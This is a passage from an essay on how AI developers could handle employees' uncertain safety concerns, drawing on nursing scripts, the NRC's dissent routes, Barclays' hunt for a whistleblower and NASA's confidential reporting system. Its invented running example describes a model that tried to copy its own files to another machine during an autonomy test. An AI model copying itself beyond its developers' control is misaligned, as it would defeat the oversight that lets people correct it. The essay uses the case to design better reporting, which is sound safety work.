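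Early warning tools often include nurses' worry, but its meaning is not always clear, which is why *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 22 articles. The list of 37 signs helps because a junior nurse who knows that "just a bit paler" is worth mentioning is more likely to mention it. Evaluators could write a similar list, with entries such as a sudden jump in a safety score or a model remarking that it is being tested.

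### Concerned, uncomfortable, safety issue

Many hospitals teach a script, known as CUS after its key words, for when a doctor has seen the patient and disagrees with the nurse. The nurse starts with "I am concerned" and gives the reason. If the doctor carries on, the nurse says "I am uncomfortable", and then "This is a safety issue". The team agrees beforehand that the last phrase means everyone stops and listens.

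The nurse moves to the next phrase when the response to the last one is inadequate, so a stronger phrase doesn't require better evidence or more certainty. The script starts with the statements that are hardest to get wrong. "I am concerned" is true even if the patient turns out to be fine, but "This is a safety issue" is a claim about the patient and could be wrong. The person who watched a doctor insert a chest drain and kept quiet for lack of experience could have said "I'm concerned that he's in so much pain" without claiming to know anything about chest drains.

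The case for these phrases is much stronger than the case that training staff to use them changes behavior on real wards. Trainers can easily measure whether staff feel more confident after a class or speak up in a simulation that afternoon, but neither is good evidence that a nurse will challenge a surgeon six months later. A script also doesn't reduce the fear of a bad review, and it fails if the listener hasn't learned it too.

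At an AI company, the three phrases would help most in a meeting about whether to launch. But they leave no record, so a manager who ignores all of them can later say nobody objected.

### The nuclear regulator's routes for dissent

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, an engineer who thinks a safety document is wrong first talks to a supervisor. The engineer can also take the matter to any other manager under the Open Door Policy. If talking fails, the engineer can object in writing through one of two formal routes, depending on whether the agency has already settled its position.

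| | Open-door conversation | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Any time | While a document is in draft | After the agency has taken a position |
| Who can use it | Any employee | Mainly the document's authors, contributors and reviewers | Nearly all employees, and contractors |
| Who decides | The manager approached | A senior executive above the person who will sign the document | An office director, a regional administrator or a deputy, after a panel review |
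| Next step | Either formal route | A differing professional opinion, once the document is out | An appeal, for employees only |
| Time target | None | 11 to 15 business days | 11 to 21 business days |

The eligibility rules and roles come from two staff directives, NRC (2020) on non-concurrence and NRC (2023) on differing professional opinions. The time targets date from March 2026.

Before an NRC document goes out, the people responsible for its content sign to show that they agree. Someone who won't sign can file a non-concurrence, a form that gives their reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission, and an alternative. Their supervisor adds comments, and an executive decides. NRC normally has to finish this process before it issues the document, and managers may not hold the employee responsible for the delay. NRC then keeps the form with the final document as an official record.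 For example, when NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, they told the commissioners that they had considered an alternative view raised in a non-concurrence.

Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, noted an exception that let the signer issue a document early for a "compelling reason". Harrison recommended that the signer first coordinate with the head of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the program. An AI developer would need a similar check, because someone is likely to treat an approaching launch date as a compelling reason.

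A differing professional opinion gets a more independent review. A panel of NRC experts who are independent of the disputed issue examines the opinion and reports to the decision-maker, who must give the employee a decision and explain it. The employee has a say in setting up the panel, which traditionally had three members. An employee who disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office involved reports directly to them.

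At an AI company, an employee who saw a ten-day safety test end on day six could refuse to sign the evaluation summary before launch. After launch, the employee could ask for a review panel that excludes everyone who approved the shortened test.

### How often staff use the routes, and what happens to them

NRC staff rarely use the formal routes. The agency makes thousands of decisions a year, and according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), staff formally object about ten times a year or fewer. The low number could mean that staff settle nearly everything in conversation, or that they are afraid to file. Harrison reported that NRC can't measure how many disagreements staff resolve informally.

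There are signs of fear. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported on a survey of employees who had filed non-concurrences. Of the respondents, 75% said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought managers had passed them over for promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

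These percentages are less precise than they look. The first three are what six, five and two people out of eight would produce, although a larger group could produce them too. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, obtained unredacted results from a similar survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions. Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the agency, inferred from the percentages that nine people had answered in 2013. In 2016, every respondent (possibly only one person) reported a negative consequence.

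The evidence that managers deliberately punished people is also incomplete. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which contains the agency's own study of reprisal, describes a 2010 inspector general's audit. The auditors confirmed that several employees had received lower ratings right after they filed a non-concurrence, but they couldn't show that the filing was the cause. An NRC spokesman pointed to a division chief who had filed an objection and kept his job, but that is weak reassurance for junior staff, who have less standing.

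In the much larger 2015 survey of all NRC staff, 77% thought it was safe to speak up at the agency, but only about 62% said they would be willing to use the formal routes. About a third believed that using them hurts careers, and about half didn't know. Of the roughly 15% who were unwilling to use them, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. So a formal route can put off people who feel able to speak in other ways, which is a good reason to offer a less formal option too.

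Other agencies have had similar trouble. *Stifling Dissent*, the Project On Government Oversight's review of dissent channels at six federal agencies, found that many employees called the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation. It found few public examples of dissent changing a policy.

### What NRC changed in 2026

Both formal routes remain in force. NRC revised them in March 2026, after Congress and the White House pressed it to become more efficient. There is no sign that NRC has withdrawn the Open Door Policy. On September 18, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a letter in which two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about NRC's current overhaul of its rules.

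The biggest change is speed. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days, and the NRC's target for differing professional opinions was 135 business days (about six months), which it didn't always meet. Two non-concurrences in a pilot averaged 7.5 business days. To meet the new targets, the NRC has staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. It also checks whether it has already dealt with the issue and uses a screening tool to decide how much effort each case deserves.

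Faster answers should help anyone with a gray-area concern, since a correct answer six months after a launch is of little use. But faster reviews could also be less thorough, and two pilot cases are far too few to tell whether they are. Mike King, NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

The screening tool ranks cases by safety significance, which is sensible as long as the people using it don't mistake weak evidence for low significance. Harrison had recommended that employees rate each objection high, medium or low on urgency, safety significance and complexity, but not on certainty. Those ratings suit an expert who has studied a document and disagrees with it, but someone who only suspects a problem doesn't yet have a differing opinion or an alternative to propose. An AI developer that copied NRC's routes would still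 need a channel for questions.

### Concerns that get stuck at the informal level

Concerns can also get lost in a channel meant for questions. Suppose the employee asks a manager about the shortened test. The manager sincerely promises to look into it, then forgets. The employee thinks the company now knows, and colleagues who hear that someone has raised the matter stop worrying about it. There is no record and no deadline. If the manager later gives the employee a bad review for being negative, the employee will struggle to show that they ever raised a safety concern.

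A recipient may prefer that a concern remain a question, because a question takes less work to handle than a case. In advice to the NRC, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended "off-ramps" that let people resolve disagreements without escalating them. This is good advice when people have actually resolved the disagreement, but a recipient who wants a concern to go away can use the same off-ramp.

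Under NRC's rules, dissent can disappear from the official copy of a document. An employee who disagrees with a document can ask to come off the list of people who must agree to it, without filing a non-concurrence. NRC then removes the employee's signature block completely from the official copy, so a later reader would see only the people who agreed. The supervisor is supposed to tell the signer about the disagreement, and nobody may take an employee off the list to stop them from filing a non-concurrence.

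AI developers could have the same problem. Anthropic's duties to investigate and keep records don't clearly cover informal inquiries, and OpenAI sets no deadlines for its safety track.

Still, an informal level can be worth having even if it loses many concerns. In the invented example from the discussion of reporting thresholds, staff reported 8 of 20 real problems under a high threshold and 18 under a low one. Suppose the company gets the low threshold by accepting informal questions, and everyone who would have filed a formal report now asks a question instead. The company still learns of more real problems than it would from formal reports alone, as long as the recipients lose fewer than 10 of the 18, or 56%. If they lose more than that, formal reports alone would work better.

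Automatic logging is the easiest way to reduce the losses. When an employee sends a question by email or chat, the system can record the date, the subject and the person who has to answer. After a conversation, the recipient can send a one-line summary to the same log. The employee should be able to see and correct the entry.

Logging questions can discourage people who ask informally to avoid a record. The log should therefore contain as little as possible about individuals. For example, a question about whether the bioweapons filter is on in the public version can be logged without naming the colleague who prompted it. The NRC similarly asks people who file non-concurrences to use job titles instead of names, to avoid discouraging others. A few employees will stay silent anyway, but logging is still worthwhile because an answer is of little use if nobody can find it later.

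A log can also fill up with unanswered questions, so the company needs a rule that turns a question into a review without anyone having to complain. The rule could apply if nobody has answered within three working days, if a launch is about to make the answer useless, or if a second person independently asks the same thing. Questions about possible catastrophes should go straight to review, however unsure the person asking is. This adds to the reviewers' work, but only for concerns that are severe, urgent, neglected or repeated.

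The rule also protects employees from looking stubborn when they press a manager a second time, because the deadline applies to every question. But recipients could defeat the rule by replying "looks fine" to everything, so they should have to write down what they checked. A reply such as "I asked the team and they're happy" should not count as an answer to a question about that team's work.

Employees also need the right to move a concern up a level without the recipient's permission or new evidence. NRC comes close to this. When someone files a non-concurrence, the program's manager may first try to settle it in a meeting with the decision-maker. If they agree and the employee withdraws the objection, the case closes. Otherwise the formal process continues, so the employee decides whether an informal solution is good enough. The employee can still raise the same concern later as a differing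 professional opinion.

This right is valuable but can't replace a promotion rule, because the people who most doubt their own judgment are the least likely to use it. People also need protection from their first question onward, because if a company's promise against retaliation starts only with a formal report, raising a concern informally carries the most risk.

None of this helps if the recipient checks carefully and gets the answer wrong. But the log would at least preserve the question and the reasoning, so someone can reopen the matter when another evaluator sees the same thing.

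### An example form

The form below is an invented example about the evaluator who saw a model try to copy its own files. It has separate entries for whether the event happened and whether the model caused it, so that readers can see which of the two is in doubt. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 29% chance that the concern is real (0.95 × 0.3). The evaluator had to fill in only the first field and the response requested.

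| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | On Monday, in one run of the autonomy test, the model tried to copy its own files to another machine. Log attached. |
| Why it seems odd | Copying the files would not have helped the model finish the task. |
| How sure that it happened | 95% |
| How sure that the model caused it, not a software fault | 30% |
| How bad if real | Severe. The model might be able to get out of the company's control. |
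| Checked so far | Twenty reruns, all normal. That is too few to rule out a rare behavior. |
| Not checked | Whether the test software can send the copy command by itself. The infrastructure team should know. |
| Rule broken | Don't know |
| Response requested | Review by someone who didn't build the test. Pause the launch only if the review is unfinished by Thursday evening. |
| Deadline | Thursday, 5 p.m. The launch decision is on Friday morning. |
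| If nobody answers in time | The report goes automatically to the head of safety and the person approving the launch, who must reply in writing before the launch. |
| Added by the recipient | Logged Monday, 4:10 p.m. An infrastructure engineer will check the command history and reply by Tuesday noon. |

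## Anonymity, confidentiality and pooled reports

The example form has no field for the evaluator's name, though anyone who knows who ran the autonomy test on Monday could probably guess it. Reports can be named, confidential or anonymous. Everyone who handles a named report can see who wrote it. The recipient of a confidential report knows the author's name but must not reveal it, and the recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know who wrote it.

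Anonymous contact can be one-way or two-way. An unsigned letter is one-way because nobody can reply to it. In a two-way system, the person reporting gets a password and can log in later to answer questions without giving a name.

| | Who knows the name | Can the recipient ask questions? | Can the author later prove they reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Everyone who handles the report | Yes | Yes |
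| Confidential | The recipient | Yes | Yes, if the recipient keeps a record |
| Anonymous, two-way | Nobody | Yes, if the author logs back in | Probably, with the password |
| Anonymous, one-way | Nobody | No | Only with difficulty |

The last column matters because an employee who sues over retaliation has to show that they made a report in the first place.

### The argument for anonymity

The usual argument for anonymity has three steps, each partly true: people keep quiet because they fear being identified, anonymity removes this fear, and the company therefore hears about more real problems.

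The first has the most support. When people can report anonymously, about half of them do. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organizations, and at the median organization 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026) puts the share at 56% of its own cases. Both companies sell reporting systems, but Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), found a similar share when it surveyed 134 companies. On average, over half of the reports that qualified for legal protection were anonymous.

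These figures don't show how many people would have stayed silent without anonymity. The share of anonymous reports also varies a lot by subject. In NAVEX's data, 43% of reports about incivility were anonymous, compared with 18% of reports about product quality and safety and 7% of reports about imminent threats. (These are shares of all reports, so large organizations count for more than they do in the 55% figure.) People seem to hide their names mostly when complaining about a colleague. An engineer who suspects that test questions leaked by accident may therefore need anonymity less than one who saw a manager stop a test early.

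Anonymity also doesn't help people who expect nothing to change or who doubt their own judgment. An evaluator who is unsure whether an odd result is worth mentioning will be just as unsure if the report is anonymous.

The second step, that anonymity removes the fear, holds only if employees believe nobody can identify them. Employees at AI companies have some reason to doubt this. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a former insider who said managers would automatically learn if someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. The signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous process", meaning one where employees wouldn't have to rely on the company's assurance that they were anonymous.

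### The search for a letter writer at Barclays

On June 21, 2016, a member of Barclays' board received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to be a long-term shareholder. The author raised concerns about a senior person the bank had hired, and about how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. A second letter with similar complaints arrived three days later, apparently from a group of Barclays employees.

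The *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main bank regulators, describes what Staley did next. He left the second letter alone because he recognized that the bank's whistleblowing policy could cover it. But he thought the first came from an outsider with malicious motives, and on June 28 he asked the bank's security team to find its author. Colleagues advised against this the next day, and he stopped. On July 8, Compliance told him the allegations about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing and, without checking, told the security team to resume.

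By July 27, contacts in the United States had supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. The security team then tried to get video footage of the purchase and failed, which ended the search. Barclays had a policy that protected anonymous whistleblowers, and senior staff had given the right advice, but in the end the author was protected by the team's failure to get the footage.

The two regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430, according to *Barclays boss Jes Staley fined over £600,000* (Morrison, 2018). The FCA, one of the two, said the total would have been £917,800 if he hadn't settled early. The Bank of England announced that Barclays had also agreed to tell both regulators every year, until the end of 2020, about any attempt it had made to identify an anonymous whistleblower. An AI developer could adopt a similar measure with little effort by logging every such attempt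 and sending the log to its board.

Staley saw the letter as a malicious attack on a colleague, even though he believed some of its claims about the colleague's past were correct. The bank's own investigators later found the allegations unsubstantiated. Gray-area concerns are likely to provoke similar reactions, because most will turn out to be nothing and the people they embarrass will often feel wronged and want to know who raised them. Finding that person could also be much easier at an AI company, where a list of who opened a particular set of test logs may be a better clue than a postage receipt.

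### Whether recipients believe anonymous reports

The third step of the argument is the weakest, because a report surfaces a problem only if the recipient acts on it. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations* (Hunton and Rose, 2011), a well-known experimental paper on this point, is now useless as evidence. In the experiment, 83 members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, judged an allegation of financial wrongdoing by executives. The published results suggested that an anonymous allegation might be less effective than one from a known source. The journal retracted the paper in 2015, according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015). Hunton had supplied the data and provided nothing to support their validity, and his university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated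 data in two other studies. Rose asked for the retraction.

The retraction doesn't show that the conclusion was false, and an experiment that didn't involve Hunton had a similar result. *Chief audit executives' evaluations of whistle-blowing allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) found that its 79 participants, all heads of internal audit or their deputies, considered anonymous reports significantly less credible than named ones. The participants also gave less credence to allegations that exposed serious weaknesses in a company's internal controls, which would reflect badly on the auditors. But they put more resources into investigating those allegations, so a low credibility rating doesn't have to mean a weak response.

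Two-way contact may close the credibility gap between anonymous and identified whistleblowers. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) describes an online experiment in which investigators read simulated exchanges with a whistleblower. They found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than identified ones when communication was one-way, but the difference was not statistically significant when it was two-way. A small experiment can miss a modest difference, so this doesn't prove that the gap disappears. Two-way contact also requires reporters to return to their reports. At the median organization in NAVEX's data, they returned to only 31% of anonymous reports, though that was a five-year high, so a recipient who posts a question such as "Which run was this?" will usually get no answer.

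The reporting threshold formula shows how much this loss of credibility can matter. In the earlier example, an employee at the first company needed to be 36% sure before reporting, with a penalty of 4 for being wrong and a 0.5 chance of action. Suppose anonymity cuts that penalty to 1.

| Chance that the company acts on an anonymous report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (as for a named report) | 18% |
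| 0.3 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 40% |

If the chance of action falls below about 0.23, anonymous reporting is less attractive than signing. Employees who understand this can still sign, so offering anonymity does them no harm. But Kaplan and Schultz describe a concern that adding an anonymous channel could make a whole reporting system less effective, partly because organizations may take anonymous reports less seriously and find them harder to follow up. Someone who would otherwise have signed a detailed report might also send an anonymous one with little detail.

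More weak reports can also make recipients less willing to investigate. In a laboratory experiment described in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehavior. But some of the reports had no merit, which reduced prosecutors' incentive to investigate and undid some of the benefit. The experiment tested protection in general, with participants playing the prosecutors, so it's only an analogy for an anonymous safety channel.

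Figures from real companies don't settle the question. NAVEX reports that the median organization substantiated 44% of the allegations it resolved, while the Australian companies substantiated an average of 24%. Both figures mix named and anonymous reports. NAVEX also leaves out cases that closed for lack of information, which is how one would expect a vague anonymous report to end. Online reports are more often anonymous than phone reports (71% against 50% at the median), yet NAVEX says that companies substantiate online reports at a higher rate. This is mildly encouraging, but people may use the web and the phone for different kinds of problem.

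ASIC found that companies with a smaller share of anonymous reports got more reports per employee. The median was 0.75 reports per 100 employees where at most a quarter were anonymous, compared with 0.49 where more than three-quarters were. This is probably because employees who trust their company both report more and give their names more often; I doubt that anonymity put people off. If so, a falling anonymous share is a good sign as long as the number of reports doesn't fall too.

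### How NASA collects names and then gets rid of them

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling anyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

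The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such near misses, but it also punishes pilots who break the rules. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explain how it works:

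1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened, online or on paper. A strip at the top of the form holds their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how to handle it. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organization with the authority to fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event into one record and choose which ones to study in detail. They may phone the author with questions.
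4. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the author as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It also removes the names of other people and anything else that might identify them.
5. The finished record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System are confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. NASA can ask the reporter questions before it removes the name, and can't disclose the name later because it no longer has it. The analysts are mostly retired controllers and mechanics, along with active and retired pilots, and NASA doesn't let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA says nobody has breached confidentiality since NASA took over the program.

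Pilots also get limited protection from penalties. The FAA doesn't use the reports in enforcement, but it may learn about the same mistake from another source. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot meets four conditions. The violation must have been accidental. It must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. And the pilot must use the returned strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it. The ten-day limit gives pilots a reason to report before they know whether they are in trouble.

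The promise of confidentiality does not cover reports of accidents or crimes. NASA passes these to the authorities with the names still on them, and warns people not to send them to ASRS.

NASA's reporting system has received more than 2.3 million reports. It averaged about 400 a month when it started and now generally gets over 10,000, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. According to a 2018 article by the pilots' association AOPA, around 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so people don't use the system only to avoid penalties.

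NASA has sent out over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. After one of them, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X marking a closed area, so that nobody would mistake the area for an active one. But NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, and its *ASRS Database Online* warns that the reports are unverified. Nobody can count the accidents the system may have prevented, either. The volume of reports is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, but much weaker evidence of how many lives it has saved.

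An AI developer could imitate the separate host by sending reports to someone with no say over launches, pay or promotion. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a paper on the ASRS model, describes similar programs inside airlines. Pilots report mistakes to their own airline under an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA that gives pilots limited immunity from discipline. The involvement of the union and the FAA makes the promise of immunity more believable. Most AI researchers have no union, and no regulator plays the FAA's role, so a developer would have to find someone else to hold it to its promise.

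ASRS would also be too slow for the evaluator, who reports on Monday about a launch decision on Friday. Its protection depends partly on how many people could have written a given report. Thousands of crews fly into the same airports, so a report about a confusing approach to Dulles could have come from almost any of them.

### When only three people could have written it

Suppose eight people saw the model try to copy its own files, but only three of them knew about the twenty clean reruns mentioned in the report. A manager who reads an anonymous copy has a one-in-three chance of guessing the author. If one of the three argued about the result in a meeting, and the manager thinks this makes that person four times as likely to have written the report as either of the others, the probability that they wrote it rises to 67% (4 out of 6).

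Removing the name has done little to protect this person. A manager doesn't need proof to give someone duller work, and the author of an anonymous report may find it hard to show that the manager knew who wrote it. The manager may also guess wrong and punish someone who never reported anything. Even a perfectly anonymous report leaves this problem, because all eight know that somebody spoke as soon as a reviewer asks for Monday's logs.

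Leaving out the reruns would increase the number of people who could have sent the report from three to eight, but the reviewer would then waste time repeating the reruns or assume that nobody had checked anything. An even vaguer report, such as "a recent safety test produced a worrying result", could have come from a hundred people, but the reviewer might have to look through twenty tests to find the right one. At three hours per test, the review would then cost $12,000 instead of $600. It is better to give the recipient every detail and let the recipient decide how much to pass on, as NASA does.

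Waiting can also enlarge the group of possible reporters. If the evaluation team circulates its results to forty people next week, a concern raised after that could have come from any of them. Waiting makes sense for a worry about how the company has run its tests over the past year, but it's useless when the launch decision is on Friday. The recipient can sometimes protect the reporter without the delay by asking for the logs of all ten tests from that week and calling it a routine check. This works best if the company already carries out routine checks, because otherwise people will notice that the first one began the day after an argument.

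The best protection for a small team is probably an intermediary who knows the author's name, asks the questions, and presents the concern as their own. The intermediary can tell the reviewer that the source is reliable, an assurance that an unsigned report lacks. Recipients may also take secondhand reports more seriously than one would expect. In an analysis described in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. Compliance officers suggested that firsthand reports are more often frivolous or personally motivated. Perhaps people also pass on a secondhand story only when it seems convincing. The secondhand reports came from ordinary employees, not trained intermediaries, so the result is weak evidence at most that intermediaries would be taken seriously.

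Intermediaries can garble technical details, especially if they have never run a safety test. They can also come under pressure to reveal the author's name. Barclays' Compliance team might have faced such pressure if it had known who wrote the letter. An intermediary on the company's payroll should therefore follow NASA's example by giving the author a dated receipt, then destroying its record of the name once it has no more questions.

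When only three people could have written a report, no design can guarantee that nobody will guess who did, and a company that claims otherwise will lose its employees' trust the first time someone guesses. The company can still watch for retaliation. AIWI notes that OpenAI checks back 30 to 45 days after closing a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment. For a safety concern, someone outside the team could look at the next performance ratings and assignments of all eight people who saw the result. That would protect a person the manager wrongly suspects, without revealing which of the eight had spoken.

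### Pooling weak suspicions

Several people often hold different pieces of weak evidence about the same problem, but none of them thinks their own piece is worth reporting.

In the earlier example of the leaked test questions, suppose that before anyone notices anything, there is a 5% chance of a leak. One engineer sees a sudden jump in the model's score. Another notices that the model does worse when someone rewords the questions. A third finds a suspicious file name in a list of training data. Suppose each observation is three times as likely if the questions leaked as if they didn't.

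These are easiest to combine as odds. A 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each observation multiplies the first number by 3. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so odds of 27 to 19 give a probability of 27/46.

| Independent observations | Odds of a leak | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Three | 27 to 19 | 59% |

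Each engineer alone would put the chance at 14%. At the company where the reporting threshold was 36%, none of them would speak, and the company would never learn that together they had good reason to think the test was worthless.

The multiplication works only if the observations are independent, meaning that nothing apart from the leak makes them likely to occur together. If all three engineers saw the same jump on the same chart, their reports count as one observation and the probability stays at 14%. Observations can also be partly independent. Suppose the second and third engineers looked at different data, but only because the first had made them suspicious, so each of their observations multiplies the odds by 1.5. The combined factor is then 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75, and the probability is 26%.

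A recipient who is counting reports should ask each sender how they learned of the concern, because several reports may share one source. Anonymity makes this harder. Three unsigned messages might come from three people who noticed the problem independently, three people who discussed it with each other, or one person who wrote three times. Confidential reports rule out the last possibility because the recipient can see who sent each one.

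Silence can also be evidence. Suppose eight engineers are equally able to notice a leak, and each would report it 30% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. If three report it and five don't, the five silences lower the probability of a leak from 59%, based on the reports alone, to 29%. If the reporting rates were instead 3% and 1%, each report would be equally strong evidence, but the five silences would lower the probability only to 56%. So the less often a company's staff report concerns, the less it should infer from most of them staying silent.

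### Escrows and the cost of waiting for a match

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed a way to pool allegations that people are afraid to make alone. Someone deposits an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only when certain conditions are met, such as a second person accusing the same individual, so nobody has to go first. Sexual harassment was one of their main examples.

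Callisto, an American nonprofit, built a system like this for survivors of sexual assault at colleges. A survivor enters details that identify the perpetrator, and the system encrypts them. If another survivor identifies the same person, a counselor contacts each of them. Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the tech industry, offers a "digital safe" where people can leave information, and can connect those with similar concerns.

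Matching reports is much easier when they are about a person. Two survivors' reports clearly match if they name the same man. But the three engineers would have deposited notes about a score, some reworded questions and a file name, and simple software wouldn't connect them. Someone who knows how the test works would have to read all three. An expert inside the company would need access to the deposits before there is a match, which weakens the promise that nobody will look. If the expert were outside the company, employees would have to hand over confidential details, and OpenAI counts unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

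Waiting for a match is an even bigger drawback. Suppose eight people see a real problem and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 83%, but if the intermediary waits for two reports, the chance falls to 50%. An escrow might make people more willing to report, knowing they won't be alone, but each person's chance of reporting would have to rise from 20% to about 35% to make up for the loss. With only three witnesses, the chance falls from 49% to 10%, so an escrow works worst in small teams, where people most need protection.

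The second report may also come after the harm. Some delay is reasonable for an allegation against a person, because a false accusation can ruin someone and one person's word may not be enough to act on, but checking a dataset for leaked questions doesn't carry that risk. On the earlier figures, a possible $1 million problem is worth reviewing even at a probability of 0.06%. Each engineer's 14% is more than 200 times that, so the company has no good reason to wait for the other two.

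A safety channel should therefore usually withhold the name and send the warning at once. The intermediary passes on what the engineer saw and reveals who reported it only if the engineer agrees, perhaps after learning that two colleagues noticed something similar. A report of a possible catastrophe should not be held, but when the content of any other report would identify its author, the engineer could ask the intermediary to hold it for a match, with a deadline: "Keep this until someone else raises the same test, or until Wednesday noon, whichever comes first."

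### Asking an outside expert

An employee who can't wait for a match but isn't ready to report can ask someone outside the company whether the worry makes sense. AIWI's Third Opinion service is meant for this. The employee stays anonymous, chooses independent experts with AIWI, and asks them questions through a secure platform without revealing confidential information.

This helps with doubt about one's own judgment, which anonymity and escrow do little to resolve. The evaluator could ask, "If a model does something dangerous once and then behaves normally in twenty reruns, how reassuring is that?" An expert can explain that it isn't very reassuring and suggest checking whether the test software could have sent the command by itself. The evaluator might then return to the company with a better report and more confidence.

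But the expert can't look at the logs and has to rely on the evaluator's description. An evaluator who has misunderstood the test will describe it wrongly and get sound advice about a different problem. A junior employee may also not know which details are confidential, or may remove so much that nothing useful remains. An in-house expert with access to the logs and no stake in the launch could answer better and faster, if the evaluator trusted that person enough to ask.

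## Who has to find the evidence after a concern is raised

An outside expert can't look at a company's logs, and often the worried employee can't either. But when an engineer says they suspect that test questions leaked into the training data, a manager will naturally ask, "Do you have any evidence?" If the answer is no, the conversation may end there.

The manager needs to decide who should look for the evidence and what the company should do in the meantime. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to find the evidence, and the defendant goes free if there isn't enough. A company can easily start handling safety concerns the same way, so that the person who raised the concern has to find the evidence, and the launch goes ahead if there isn't enough. The company could instead look for the evidence itself and hold off on risky steps while it looks.

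### The case for asking reporters to prove it

Managers have sensible reasons to ask for evidence. Reviews take time, and people who have to support their claims will make fewer careless ones. The reporter saw what happened, so they usually know more about it than whoever reads the report. An unsupported claim can also hurt an innocent colleague.

The argument about time includes only the reviewer's hours. Suppose an engineer with access to the training data can search it for the test questions in an hour. The engineer who noticed the odd score might spend five hours comparing results and asking around without finding out whether the questions were there. Those five hours also discourage reporting. In the threshold formula, adding them to the effort of a report raises the threshold from 36% to 71% at the first company and from 9% to 38% at the second, which would erase what the second company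 had gained from being easy to talk to.

People who report a concern know most about what they saw, but they seldom know why it happened, and the cause usually determines whether it is dangerous. The evaluator who saw a model try to copy its own files can supply the run, the time and the command, but only the infrastructure team is likely to know whether the test software could have sent that command by itself. Some questions are far beyond what one person can answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators of misbehaving AI agents to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For more thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how that affects the behavior, which an employee with only a suspicion cannot do.

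An employee who looks for proof may also get into trouble, because opening restricted files without a work reason can break a company's rules.

The risk to colleagues is real, but having the person with the concern gather evidence can make it worse. One of the hospital staff who felt they needed proof kept a dated log of a colleague's actions. A colleague who doesn't know about such a log has no chance to explain. By contrast, an engineer can spend fifteen minutes checking whether a filter is on without harming anyone.

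Some requests for evidence are still fair. If the evaluator has the log open on their screen, they should attach it. Someone who accuses a colleague of lying should be able to say what the lie was. A company that has already given a careful answer can reasonably ask for new evidence before repeating the review.

### How NASA's engineers came to have to prove danger

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of it. On February 1 the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the decisions made between the strike and the breakup, almost hour by hour, in a section called *Decision-making during the flight*.

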